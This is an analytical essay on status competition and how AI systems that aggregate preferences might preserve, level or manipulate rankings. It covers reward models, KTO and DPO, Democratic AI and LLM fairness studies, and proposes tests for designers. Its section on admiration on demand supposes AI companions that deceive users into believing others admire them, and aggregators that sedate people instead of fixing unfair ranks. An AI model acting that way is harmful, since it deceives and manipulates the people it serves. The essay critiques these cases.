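Suppose two villages have five people each, and each person gets one point for everyone ranked below them. If all ten people agreed on one ranking, their scores would total 45, one point for each pair. If each village ranks its own members above the other village's, its members see their own scores as 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, which add up to 35, so the total for both villages is 70. The extra 25 points come from the 25 pairs with one person from each village, in which both people think they are ahead.

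Whether these points are real depends on whose opinion counts. If a person's status is how their own village ranks them, all 70 points are real. If both villages' opinions count equally, each mixed pair is a draw and the total returns to 45. The arrangement also depends on each village thinking little of the other, which could do harm when they meet. Friedman gives a milder example in *The Economics of Status*. Advertising can confer status on people who buy a product and believe the advertisements, while people who never see the advertisements don't associate the product with status, so they lose no status by not buying it. He concludes that the last thing people should want is an agreed, objective system for ranking everyone.

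### If some people count for more

In 2026 Wei Dai, who writes on philosophy and AI, suggested that status contests might not have a fixed sum even within one ranking. Some speculative theories imply that people differ in "measure", roughly how much their experiences count in the universe as a whole. Someone who exists in many simulations might have more measure than someone who exists in few. Wei Dai had an AI model write an explanation in which A has a measure of 2, B has a measure of 1, and the winner of a contest gains 10 while the loser loses 10. Weighted by measure, the total is 2 × 10 − 10 = +10 if A wins and 10 − 2 × 10 = −10 if B wins.

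The arithmetic is correct, and it resembles the earlier case in which A cared twice as much about status as the others. But unequal weights would apply to everything else too. A system that used them to rank A first would also have to give A priority for hospital treatment, other things being equal.

Wei Dai was writing about how one person might treat their own wish for status. Someone competing for status can argue that their own measure is probably high, since people with high measure have a larger share of all experiences. A reader extended this reasoning, arguing that if Alice and Bob split the measure 95% to 5% and Alice doesn't know which share is hers, she should guess 95% and steal Bob's pie. Bob can make the same argument for stealing Alice's. An aggregator can't use this argument, because it isn't one of the contestants. If A and B are equally likely to be the one with double weight,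 the expected total is zero whoever wins.

Others questioned whether measure could differ in this way, because any simulation of a conversation between two people has to include both, so running it a thousand times gives neither an advantage. Another reader doubted that one person's satisfaction counts for more on any universal scale, and thought it more likely that A and B perceive the result differently. For example, A might feel a large rise and B only a small fall. That brings the argument back to differences in what people care about, which a designer can at least try to estimate.

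### Admiration on demand

An AI system could also produce status artificially by surrounding each user with simulated people who rank below them, altering how people perceive their rank, or giving everyone a companion that admires them.

Suppose A lives in a simulated world with 100 characters who all rank below A. If the characters have no experiences, they can't think highly of anyone, so A gets no esteem from them. If they do have experiences, they are people with their own wishes, and the aggregator has to count them. A scores 100, and the others tie at 49.5 each. The average is 50, as in any ranking of 101 people, so A is 50 points above it and the others are a combined 50 points below it. At λ = 2, that is a net loss of 50. Designers might try to raise the total by creating minds that enjoy ranking low, but they would be creating people so that someone else could look down on them.

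Admiring companions are much easier to build. If a companion persuades each of A to E that they are the most impressive of the five, each believes their score is 4. The believed scores total 20, but the actual scores still total 10, and four of the five people are mistaken.

Wilkinson's reply to Farrell raises a problem here. If status is whatever people perceive, correctly or not, the companion has created ten extra points. But nobody can have status that no one else recognises, though a person can be rich without anyone else knowing. The quarterback meets this condition because his neighbours do admire him, but the companion's users don't if they wanted other people's respect.

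For an aggregator, false esteem therefore doesn't satisfy the wish. A wants B, C, D and E to respect A, and they don't, whatever A believes. Yudkowsky's example of the two boxes makes the same distinction, since Fred wants the diamond, not just the belief that he has it. Goetz similarly rejects giving everybody the sensations of high status directly, because he thinks an AI can't remove the comparison from the wish without destroying what the person valued.

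False esteem can also harm people in ways other than lowering their status. A user who wrongly thinks colleagues admire them may ask for a promotion at the wrong time or neglect a skill they need. The deception could also easily be exposed, because A to E may talk to one another.

Artificial admiration is not always deceptive. People enjoy games in which computer characters bow to them, even though they know the characters aren't real. To tell whether a case is like this, a designer can ask users beforehand whether they would still want the admiration if they knew its source. If they say yes, they wanted the experience, and the system can supply it to everyone. If they say no, a system that hides the source only appears to give them what they want.

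Drugs that dull the pain of ranking low need not deceive anyone either. It may be reasonable to take one to sleep before an exam result. But an aggregator that only adds up feelings could offer E the drug instead of investigating why E ranks last. If E's low rank comes from unfair treatment, E may then stop complaining about it.

### Putting everyone's income online

A system can change how people feel about a ranking by controlling who sees it, without changing the ranking or telling anyone a falsehood. Some of the best evidence comes from Norway, where tax records have been public since the mid-19th century. For most of that time, anyone who wanted to see them had to visit a tax office or city hall during a three-week period and leaf through a book. In 2001 the records went online. According to AEA's *Peeking on others' paychecks* (2020), nearly a quarter of Norwegians searched them in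 2013. Most searches were for people who weren't famous, probably friends and relatives, which fits Wilkinson's view that people compare themselves with those around them.

Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to test whether the change made happiness depend more on income. After 2001, only people with good internet access could easily look up incomes, so he compared how closely happiness followed income rank among people with good and poor access, before and after that year. The two groups had followed similar paths until 2001, when the link became stronger only among people with good access. Transparency increased the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

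Internet access was not random, so something else that happened around 2001, such as the dot-com crash, could have affected the two groups differently. Perez-Truglia checked this by looking at Germany, where tax records are private, and found no similar change. Online social networks could also explain the difference, since people with good internet access used them more, but the largest ones appeared only some years later.

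A wider happiness gap doesn't necessarily mean lower average happiness. Suppose the gap between the richest and poorest person grew from 1 point before 2001 to 1.29 points afterwards. If the richest gained 0.145, the poorest lost 0.145 and the effect changed evenly in between, average happiness stayed the same. If the richest gained nothing and the poorest lost 0.29, the average fell by 0.145. AEA describes both pride among the rich and gloom among the poor. In Card and colleagues' experiment with Californian salaries, only the lower-paid employees were significantly affected, which is closer to the second case. An aggregator that uses survey results like these shouldn't multiply the losses by λ, because people's answers already include any extra pain.

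Concealment can look good in the calculations for A to E. Their hierarchy scores −3 a year when positions are measured from the average and λ = 2. If none of them knows the order, nobody feels above or below average, and the score is 0, the same as if the system had levelled the ranking. But their positions haven't changed, so if the order determines who gets medical treatment first, E still waits longest.

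Concealment also protects people who benefit from unfair rankings. For example, a clerk can't complain about unequal pay without knowing what colleagues earn. Supporters of pay transparency hope it will reduce gender and racial pay gaps, and public records can discourage corruption.

There are options between publishing everything and hiding it. From 2014, Norwegians could learn who had searched for their records, which probably discouraged people from snooping on friends but still allowed searches with a good reason. AEA quotes Perez-Truglia's view that there are countless ways to disclose information, and that the task is to find those that do the least harm while keeping the benefits. A firm could publish the pay range for each job without naming anyone, or let an auditor see individual salaries. Either would help expose unfair pay without telling employees exactly which colleagues earn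 more than they do.

Visibility also affects whether separate rankings stay separate. Guzey suggests that if everybody can see every hierarchy, people are likely to combine them into a single ranking. They may also compete over how many hierarchies they are above average in. An AI system could easily speed this up. If it rates people's work, fitness and friendships and publishes the combined result, it creates the ranking of rankings that Wilkinson says doesn't exist. A designer who wants the benefit of many rankings should avoid producing a combined score, or at least show it only to people who need it.

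### Wanting what others can't have

People may still want to be ahead when nobody is watching. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, describes experiments with Kristof Madarász in which people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product after learning that some others, chosen at random, couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been trying to impress anyone, and they couldn't infer anything about the product's quality from the exclusion, because it was random. Imas concludes that people have a pure preference for having something that others don't.

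This preference could badly mislead an aggregator. Suppose ten people would each pay £10 for a print that all of them can have, which totals £100. If the system refuses to give it to one of them, and its value to the others doubles, the total rises to 9 × £20 = £180. A system that adds up willingness to pay would therefore deliberately leave someone out, unless being left out hurt that person by more than £80. The effect of excluding one person in ten may be smaller, since the experiments found that willingness to pay rose with the prospect of exclusion. But if the system ignored the excluded person's disappointment, any rise above 11% would still favour leaving someone out. A system that gives no weight to the wish that others go without would compare £90 with £100 and supply everybody.

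Imas also reports work with Graelin Mandel on physical art prints. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44% to the value of art made by a person but only 21% to the value of art made by AI. People seemed to think AI art could always be reproduced, however few copies existed. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described comparing one copy with 500 and said the number made no difference for AI art. That doesn't match the 21% in his essay, though in both accounts exclusivity matters more for human work. Praise from an AI companion that could praise anyone may likewise be worth less than praise from a person, but the experiment didn't test this.

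A system could give each of A to E a different original, so that each owns something unique. But if part of the pleasure of owning a picture is that others want it and can't have it, each person enjoys having one picture that the other four want, and misses out on the four that the others own. Giving out different originals works better if people have different tastes, for the same reason that adding rankings does.

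### Why abundance doesn't settle it

Advanced AI might make most goods extremely cheap, and it is tempting to think that people would then have little left to compete over. The economist Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), has a simple model that shows why they might compete harder for whatever stays scarce. *K* is the amount of goods that machines make, and *L* is a good in limited supply, which in his example is human labour:

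$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

Machine-made goods can raise a person's utility by up to 10, and the scarce good by up to 1. But each extra unit of *K* is worth much less than the one before, and prices depend on the value of the last unit. If *L* stays at 1, spending shifts as follows.

| Amount of machine-made goods | Share of spending on the scarce good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
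| 10 | 99% |

*L* could also be something other than human labour. Trammell's examples include natural beaches, historical artefacts and uncrowded transport routes. Cato Unbound's *Why Things Will Feel Worse As They Get Better* (2009) gives the example of schools, where good facilities won't satisfy parents who have paid a lot for a house if they also want their children to have well-prepared and motivated classmates.

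Imas and Trammell disagree about how much of this spending will go to human work. Imas expects people to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where part of a product's value is that a person provided it. Examples include care, teaching, hospitality and art. Richer households already spend relatively more on such things, and he thinks the wish for exclusivity will keep demand growing after people have enough of everything else.

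Trammell replies that inventors keep creating new goods to spend money on. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend nearly everything on singers. They didn't, because people invented other goods, such as cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink has fallen from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth as other drinks appeared. Human-made goods also take up time and space that people may prefer to use for something better.

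New goods relieve scarcity in general better than they relieve scarcity of rank. A new drink can replace an old one for someone who is thirsty, but a new ranking can replace an old one only for someone who cares about the new one, which is the condition Wilkinson's argument already needed. The value of what Trammell calls contest goods, such as legal services and marketing, also depends on how much of them rivals have. If two sides in a lawsuit both use ten times as much legal help, each still has half of the total, and the extra help is wasted unless it leads the judge to a better decision.

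Wealth can become what people compete over. Rich people already buy sports teams and newspapers partly for prestige, and Trammell expects some to compete simply for the highest place on a list of the wealthiest. He thinks wealth will gradually concentrate among people who compete by investing, because they save what others would spend. Two such people, each determined to own more than the other, could absorb almost any amount of capital. An aggregator that counts their wishes for first place could never give both enough, and nobody else could use the machines it assigned to their contest.

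## Testing what an AI system does with status

Most AI systems have no explicit rule about status, but they can still preserve a ranking, level it or ignore people's wishes about it. A language model may have one of these effects when it tells someone how to beat a colleague to a promotion, and a video app may have one when it ranks some people's videos above others. Often nobody chose the effect, so a designer has to look at how the system was trained and then test it to find out what it does.

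### One judge and one answer

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how to win a promotion that a colleague also wants. One answer explains how to get noticed ahead of the colleague, and another gives general advice on doing the job well. The developer shows both answers to a group of judges, and 70% prefer the first because they imagine themselves as the user. Reward models usually assume that this share depends on the difference between the two answers' scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂:

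$$\text{share preferring answer 1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

A share of 70% gives a difference of about 0.85, so training makes the first answer more likely. If half the judges had imagined being the colleague, and 30% of those had preferred the first answer, the overall share would have been 50% and the difference zero. Training favors the user's rank because the judges had the user in mind, without the developer ever deciding that it matters more than the colleague's.

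In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that this kind of training treats preferences as "asocial". They would rather align each system with standards that everyone affected has agreed on for its role. For an office assistant, the people affected would include the colleague.

Asking the colleague would reveal the harm, but it could cause another problem. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, uses "nosy" for what Dworkin called external preferences, those about what other people get. The chapter retells Amartya Sen's story of Prude, Lewd and a scandalous book. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, Prude chooses nobody over himself,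 and Lewd chooses himself over nobody. Lewd therefore reads the book, even though both would rather Prude read it. A system can't always leave people free in their own affairs and also give them what they unanimously prefer. Wishes for rank are nosy, so an aggregator that counts them can run into the same conflict.

Assistants that each serve one user can also intensify contests between users, as in the exam example. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs and each sends ten applications, so each employer reads 20. If every assistant sends 50, each employer reads 100, and there are still only 100 jobs. Every user may be pleased with the assistant, since sending only ten while others sent 50 would have lowered that user's chance of getting a job.

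Ranked feeds allocate a positional good directly. Viewers have limited time, so a place at the top is valuable largely because other creators are further down. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) describes how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for the feed, then daily active users for the company and revenue for the market. This chain leaves out the creators' wishes, even though the feed decides their rank.

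An AI system may also preserve a creator's rank by accident. Suppose viewers click on 10% of the videos in first place and 2% of those in fifth place, however good the videos are. A feed that treats clicks as preferences will rate the first creator's work as five times as popular as the fifth's, and will keep the first creator on top.

### Loss aversion in training

One training method takes its name from the psychologists who described loss aversion, which might suggest that it protects people from losing rank. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers that people have marked as good or bad. For each answer, *r* is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give it now than before this training. The reference point, *z*₀, is the average of *r* over the answers the model now gives. The value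 of an answer is

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if people marked it as good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if people marked it as bad} \end{cases}$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly it flattens out. If training has made a good answer eight times as likely, *r* is about 2.1, which counts as a gain of 1.1 when the reference point is 1. Training raises the total value by making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

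The two weights, λ_D and λ_U, replace the loss weight in Tversky and Kahneman's formula. Both are 1 by default, so losses don't weigh more heavily than gains unless developers change them. They mostly do so to compensate for imbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a weight of 10 to 15 on good examples and 1 on bad ones when there are ten bad examples for every good one. They suggest that more weight on bad examples may suit tasks such as preventing toxic language. Later papers treat the method as a general training tool. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual, and *SLIME* (2026) describes the weights as a way to handle imbalanced data.

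The formula does not include anyone's rank. A "loss" is a change in how likely the model is to produce some text, and the reference point is the model's own average change. If E asks for a plan to push A from first place to last and marks the answer as good, the method treats that answer as something to encourage, and doubling λ_U does not protect A.

Another starting point can affect what a model says about rankings, namely its habits before training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Suppose 60% of judges prefer the advice to level a ranking and 40% prefer the advice to keep it, but the model initially recommends levelling only 30% of the time. The odds that it recommends levelling after ideal DPO training are

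$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In DPO, a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. With β = 1, the model recommends levelling only 39% of the time after training, even though the majority prefers it. If it had started at 70%, the same judgements would have raised that to 78%. With β = 0.1, the minority's answer remains more likely only if the model initially gave it more than 58 times the probability of the majority's answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO can favour a minority's answer in this way, and that their own method with equal weights shifts the model towards the majority's.

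### A rule that won votes

An AI system can also learn from the people its decisions affect. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained one to share out money in a way that would win players' votes. In each group of four, one player, chosen at random, received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount as one another, either 10 or fewer. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then divided the fund among them.

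If one player has 10 coins, the others have 4 each and everybody contributes everything, three simple rules give these results:

| The fund pays people | Richer player ends with | Each poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| By the number of coins they gave | 16 | 6.4 |
| By the fraction of their own coins they gave | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Paying players by the fraction of their coins they contribute rewards a poor player who gives everything as much as a rich player who does. But the richer player would have kept 10 coins by giving nothing. In the experiment, richer players didn't learn to contribute more under this rule, and they contributed less when the others were poorer.

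The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, including how they voted, and then trained the AI to win these virtual players' votes. 2,508 people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the simple rules, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal payment, 60.8% against payment by number of coins, and 54.5% against payment by fraction. In the most unequal groups, where one player had 10 coins and the others had 2 or 4 each, it won 47.4% against payment by fraction, which was not reliably different from a draw. The AI's rule also paid roughly by fraction, but gave almost nothing to people who contributed less than about half of what they had.

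A second AI learned from simulated players that acted only to increase their own winnings. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid mostly the three poorer ones. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. The first AI's rule was preferred by 57.2% of people. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues also describe a contest between the AI and 61 former players, who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63.3% preferred the AI.

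The votes don't show what people wanted. Players could see what everyone gave and received, so they might have voted for more coins, for fairness or to catch up with the richer player. The AI learned to win votes without distinguishing between these motives, and it needed only a majority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority could use such a method against a minority, though they consider this less serious when the disadvantaged are the majority. With pure status this problem would be very serious, because B, C, D and E can always outvote A.

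Researchers have since developed a method that relies less on human design. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review it in *Deep mechanism design*. The method starts with a random rule and alternates between votes and retraining. After about seven cycles, it produced a rule that was more popular than strong ones designed by people. They warn that participants who know their behaviour will shape the rule may try to influence it, and they consider the whole field largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

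In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave an AI the goal of maximising players' total winnings instead of votes. Four players repeatedly received money from a pool and decided how much to return, and whatever they returned grew by 40%. The AI produced about 150% more winnings than the best of three simple rules and distributed them more equally. It stopped paying people who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds.

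The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the AI. It divided the money equally when the pool was full and increasingly by past contributions as the pool shrank. With 190 of the pool's 200 units left, only about a third of the money was shared equally, and with 150 left, almost none. Players earned slightly more under a retrained AI than under this rule, but they found the rule fairer and easier to understand, and would rather play under it again. The instructions explained how the rule worked but gave only the AI's goal, which may account for some of the difference.

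*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) applies a similar approach to networks in which some participants have many more connections than others. The learned policy protects participants at the edge from poverty, rewards contributions from those in the middle and stops resources from piling up with the best-connected. In effect, it partly levels a hierarchy to encourage cooperation.

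### What language models consider a fair share

Language models can divide goods without special training, and researchers have compared their choices with people's. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three goods to divide between A, who values them at 45, 20 and 35, and B, who values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Allocation | Value to A | Value to B |
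|---|---|---|
| A gets the third good, B gets the first, nobody gets the second | 35 | 35 |
| A gets the first good, B gets the others | 45 | 65 |
| A gets the first and third goods, B gets the second | 80 | 40 |

The first allocation is equal, but both people would be better off with the second. A system that chose the first would give up 40 points of value to remove B's lead of 20.

People in an earlier experiment often chose the allocation that minimised inequality, but four language models, all now superseded, rarely did. When the researchers asked the models to choose from a menu of allocations instead of proposing their own, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the equal one. The same model could therefore appear to favour equality in one test and not in another. The models' answers also changed when the prompt made them one of the recipients, whereas being a recipient had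 no significant effect on people's choices.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave seven models the same questions as 150 people. In each question, four pirates divide ten items. The respondent is one of the pirates and knows what every item is worth to them. Some questions asked whether the respondent's share was acceptable, and others asked whether they would swap it for another pirate's. People treated 73% of shares as fair in the first kind of question and 31% in the second. The figures for GPT-5.6-Terra were 30% and 26%. DeepSeek-R1 treated more shares as fair in the second kind (46%) than in the first (25%).

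Three of the models wrote out their reasoning, which mostly compared the share with a quarter of the total value or with other people's shares when they were asked whether it was acceptable, but was mostly about their own payoff when they were asked about swapping. Most models never made a swap that helped someone else at their own expense, though a substantial fraction of people did. Han and colleagues also trained two models on the human answers, but the models mainly learned to copy the most common answer, so minority views about fairness would disappear from such a system.

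The exception was envy-free shares, meaning those whose recipient wouldn't prefer anyone else's. The models' reasoning usually relied on a share being envy-free, however the researchers phrased the question, and most models accepted such shares more often than people did. They accepted shares with weaker guarantees less often.

The pirates' items were ordinary goods, but the result suggests what might happen with rank. If everyone wants to be first in a ranking, everyone below the top will envy whoever is there, so only a complete tie is envy-free. A model that accepts only envy-free outcomes might therefore recommend a tie in every ranking, even where most people would accept a rank below first.

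### One feed, three answers

Suppose a video feed ranks five creators, A to E, with A always at the top. The platform is thinking of shuffling the order for each viewer so that all five get equal exposure. Viewers would enjoy the variety, which is worth 2 points a year in total. The creators' status scores would change from 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 to an average of 2 each. With λ = 2, the first year looks like this:

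| How status counts | Creators | Viewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Counted from past rank | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| Counted from the group average | +3 | +2 | +5 |

The creators, viewers and videos are the same in every row. The aggregator that uses past rank as its baseline keeps the old feed, and the other two switch to equal exposure.

The result in the second row can reverse depending on how far ahead the platform looks. If creators miss their old ranks for two years, the total is −1 in each of those years and +2 in each later year, so equal exposure breaks even after three years. A six-week trial would show only the loss. If comparison with the average also counts for a third as much as comparison with the past, as in the earlier example, the total is 0 in each of the first two years and +3 in each later year.

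The loss weight, λ, matters here too. Counted from past rank, the total for the first year is 2 − 3(λ − 1), which is positive if λ is below about 1.67. The plausible range for λ is 1 to 2, so the total could be positive or negative. When only status was at stake, λ had no effect on the break-even date. It affects the date here because the viewers' gain is 2 whatever λ is.

The platform should also check how much viewers gain. If they gain more than 3 points, equal exposure wins in every row at λ = 2, and nobody has to settle how to count status. A feed with a million viewers might easily be in this position. If viewers lose 2 points, the totals are −2, −5 and +1, and the aggregator that counts from the average would make the feed worse for viewers to make the creators more equal.

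### Tests and signs of failure

One test is to swap two people's starting ranks. Suppose viewers slightly prefer C's videos to B's, so that putting C above B would be worth 0.5 points. If B starts ahead, moving C above B also causes a net status loss of 1 at λ = 2, so an aggregator that measures status gains and losses from past rank leaves B ahead. If C starts ahead, it leaves C ahead. A designer who wants to preserve ranks should expect this result, but it is a failure if the platform tells creators that their order depends on what viewers like. It would be worse if the system protected B's lead but not C's when everything else was the same, because it would then be favouring B personally.

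One test, an application of the reversal test, starts from the opposite state. If the feed already gives everyone equal exposure and a strict order is introduced, viewers lose 2 points and creators lose a net 3, measured from their past rank. The total is −5, so the system rejects this change as well as the change to equal exposure. With a language model, a designer can describe a firm considering abolishing job grades, and then a similar firm without grades considering introducing them. The model fails if it advises both firms against changing and can't give a reason such as the cost of the transition.

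In a contest, the designer should compare what happens when assistants grant everyone the same request with what happens when they help no one. For the job applicants, the designer would count the jobs filled and the hours spent by applicants and employers. If the hours rise and the number and quality of matches don't, the assistant has failed, however highly its users rate it. Testing this with thousands of real people would be expensive, but designers might start more cheaply with virtual players like those in Koster and colleagues' 2025 study. Those players predicted quite accurately how real groups would behave, even under a rule absent from their training data.

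*A test can vary the loss weight and the reference point.* With a loss weight of λ = 1, all three ways of counting status give equal exposure a total of +2. At 1.5 the totals are +2, +0.5 and +3.5, and at 2 they are +2, −1 and +5. If a system reports only one of these totals, the designer can't see the choice that produced it. Most language models have no setting for λ, but a designer can vary the wording instead, for example by describing A's fall before E's rise and then reversing the order. Han and colleagues' results are a reason to ask both whether a position is acceptable and whether its holder would swap. They recommend having the model state which criterion it used, which would at least show the designer when the criterion changes.

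*One test is to check who was left out of the data.* Suppose D and E have given up making videos because hardly anyone saw them, and the platform surveys only active creators. Without their gains, equal exposure scores −6 + 2 = −4 counted from past rank and −3 + 2 = −1 counted from the average of all five. Both scores are now negative, so the change is rejected either way, and leaving out the people at the bottom has mattered more than the choice of reference point.

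The same thing can happen in preference training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that judges may be inattentive or strategic, and that a platform's contracts help determine who the judges are. Koster and colleagues ran careful experiments, but they recruited their players online in the UK and the USA. They collected no demographic data for their 2025 study, so they couldn't tell whether their rules worked equally well for different groups.

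Adding the missing people to a simple majority vote may not be enough if they are few. The Stanford chapter describes how Community Notes, which adds context to social media posts, handles a similar problem. Community Notes estimates how much of a note's rating comes from raters who share its political slant, and selects notes that do well after allowing for this. A designer could look for changes to a feed that creators at the top and the bottom both rate well. A change that only altered creators' ranks could not pass, so those who fell would have to get something else they wanted, such as better pay or a larger audience for everyone.
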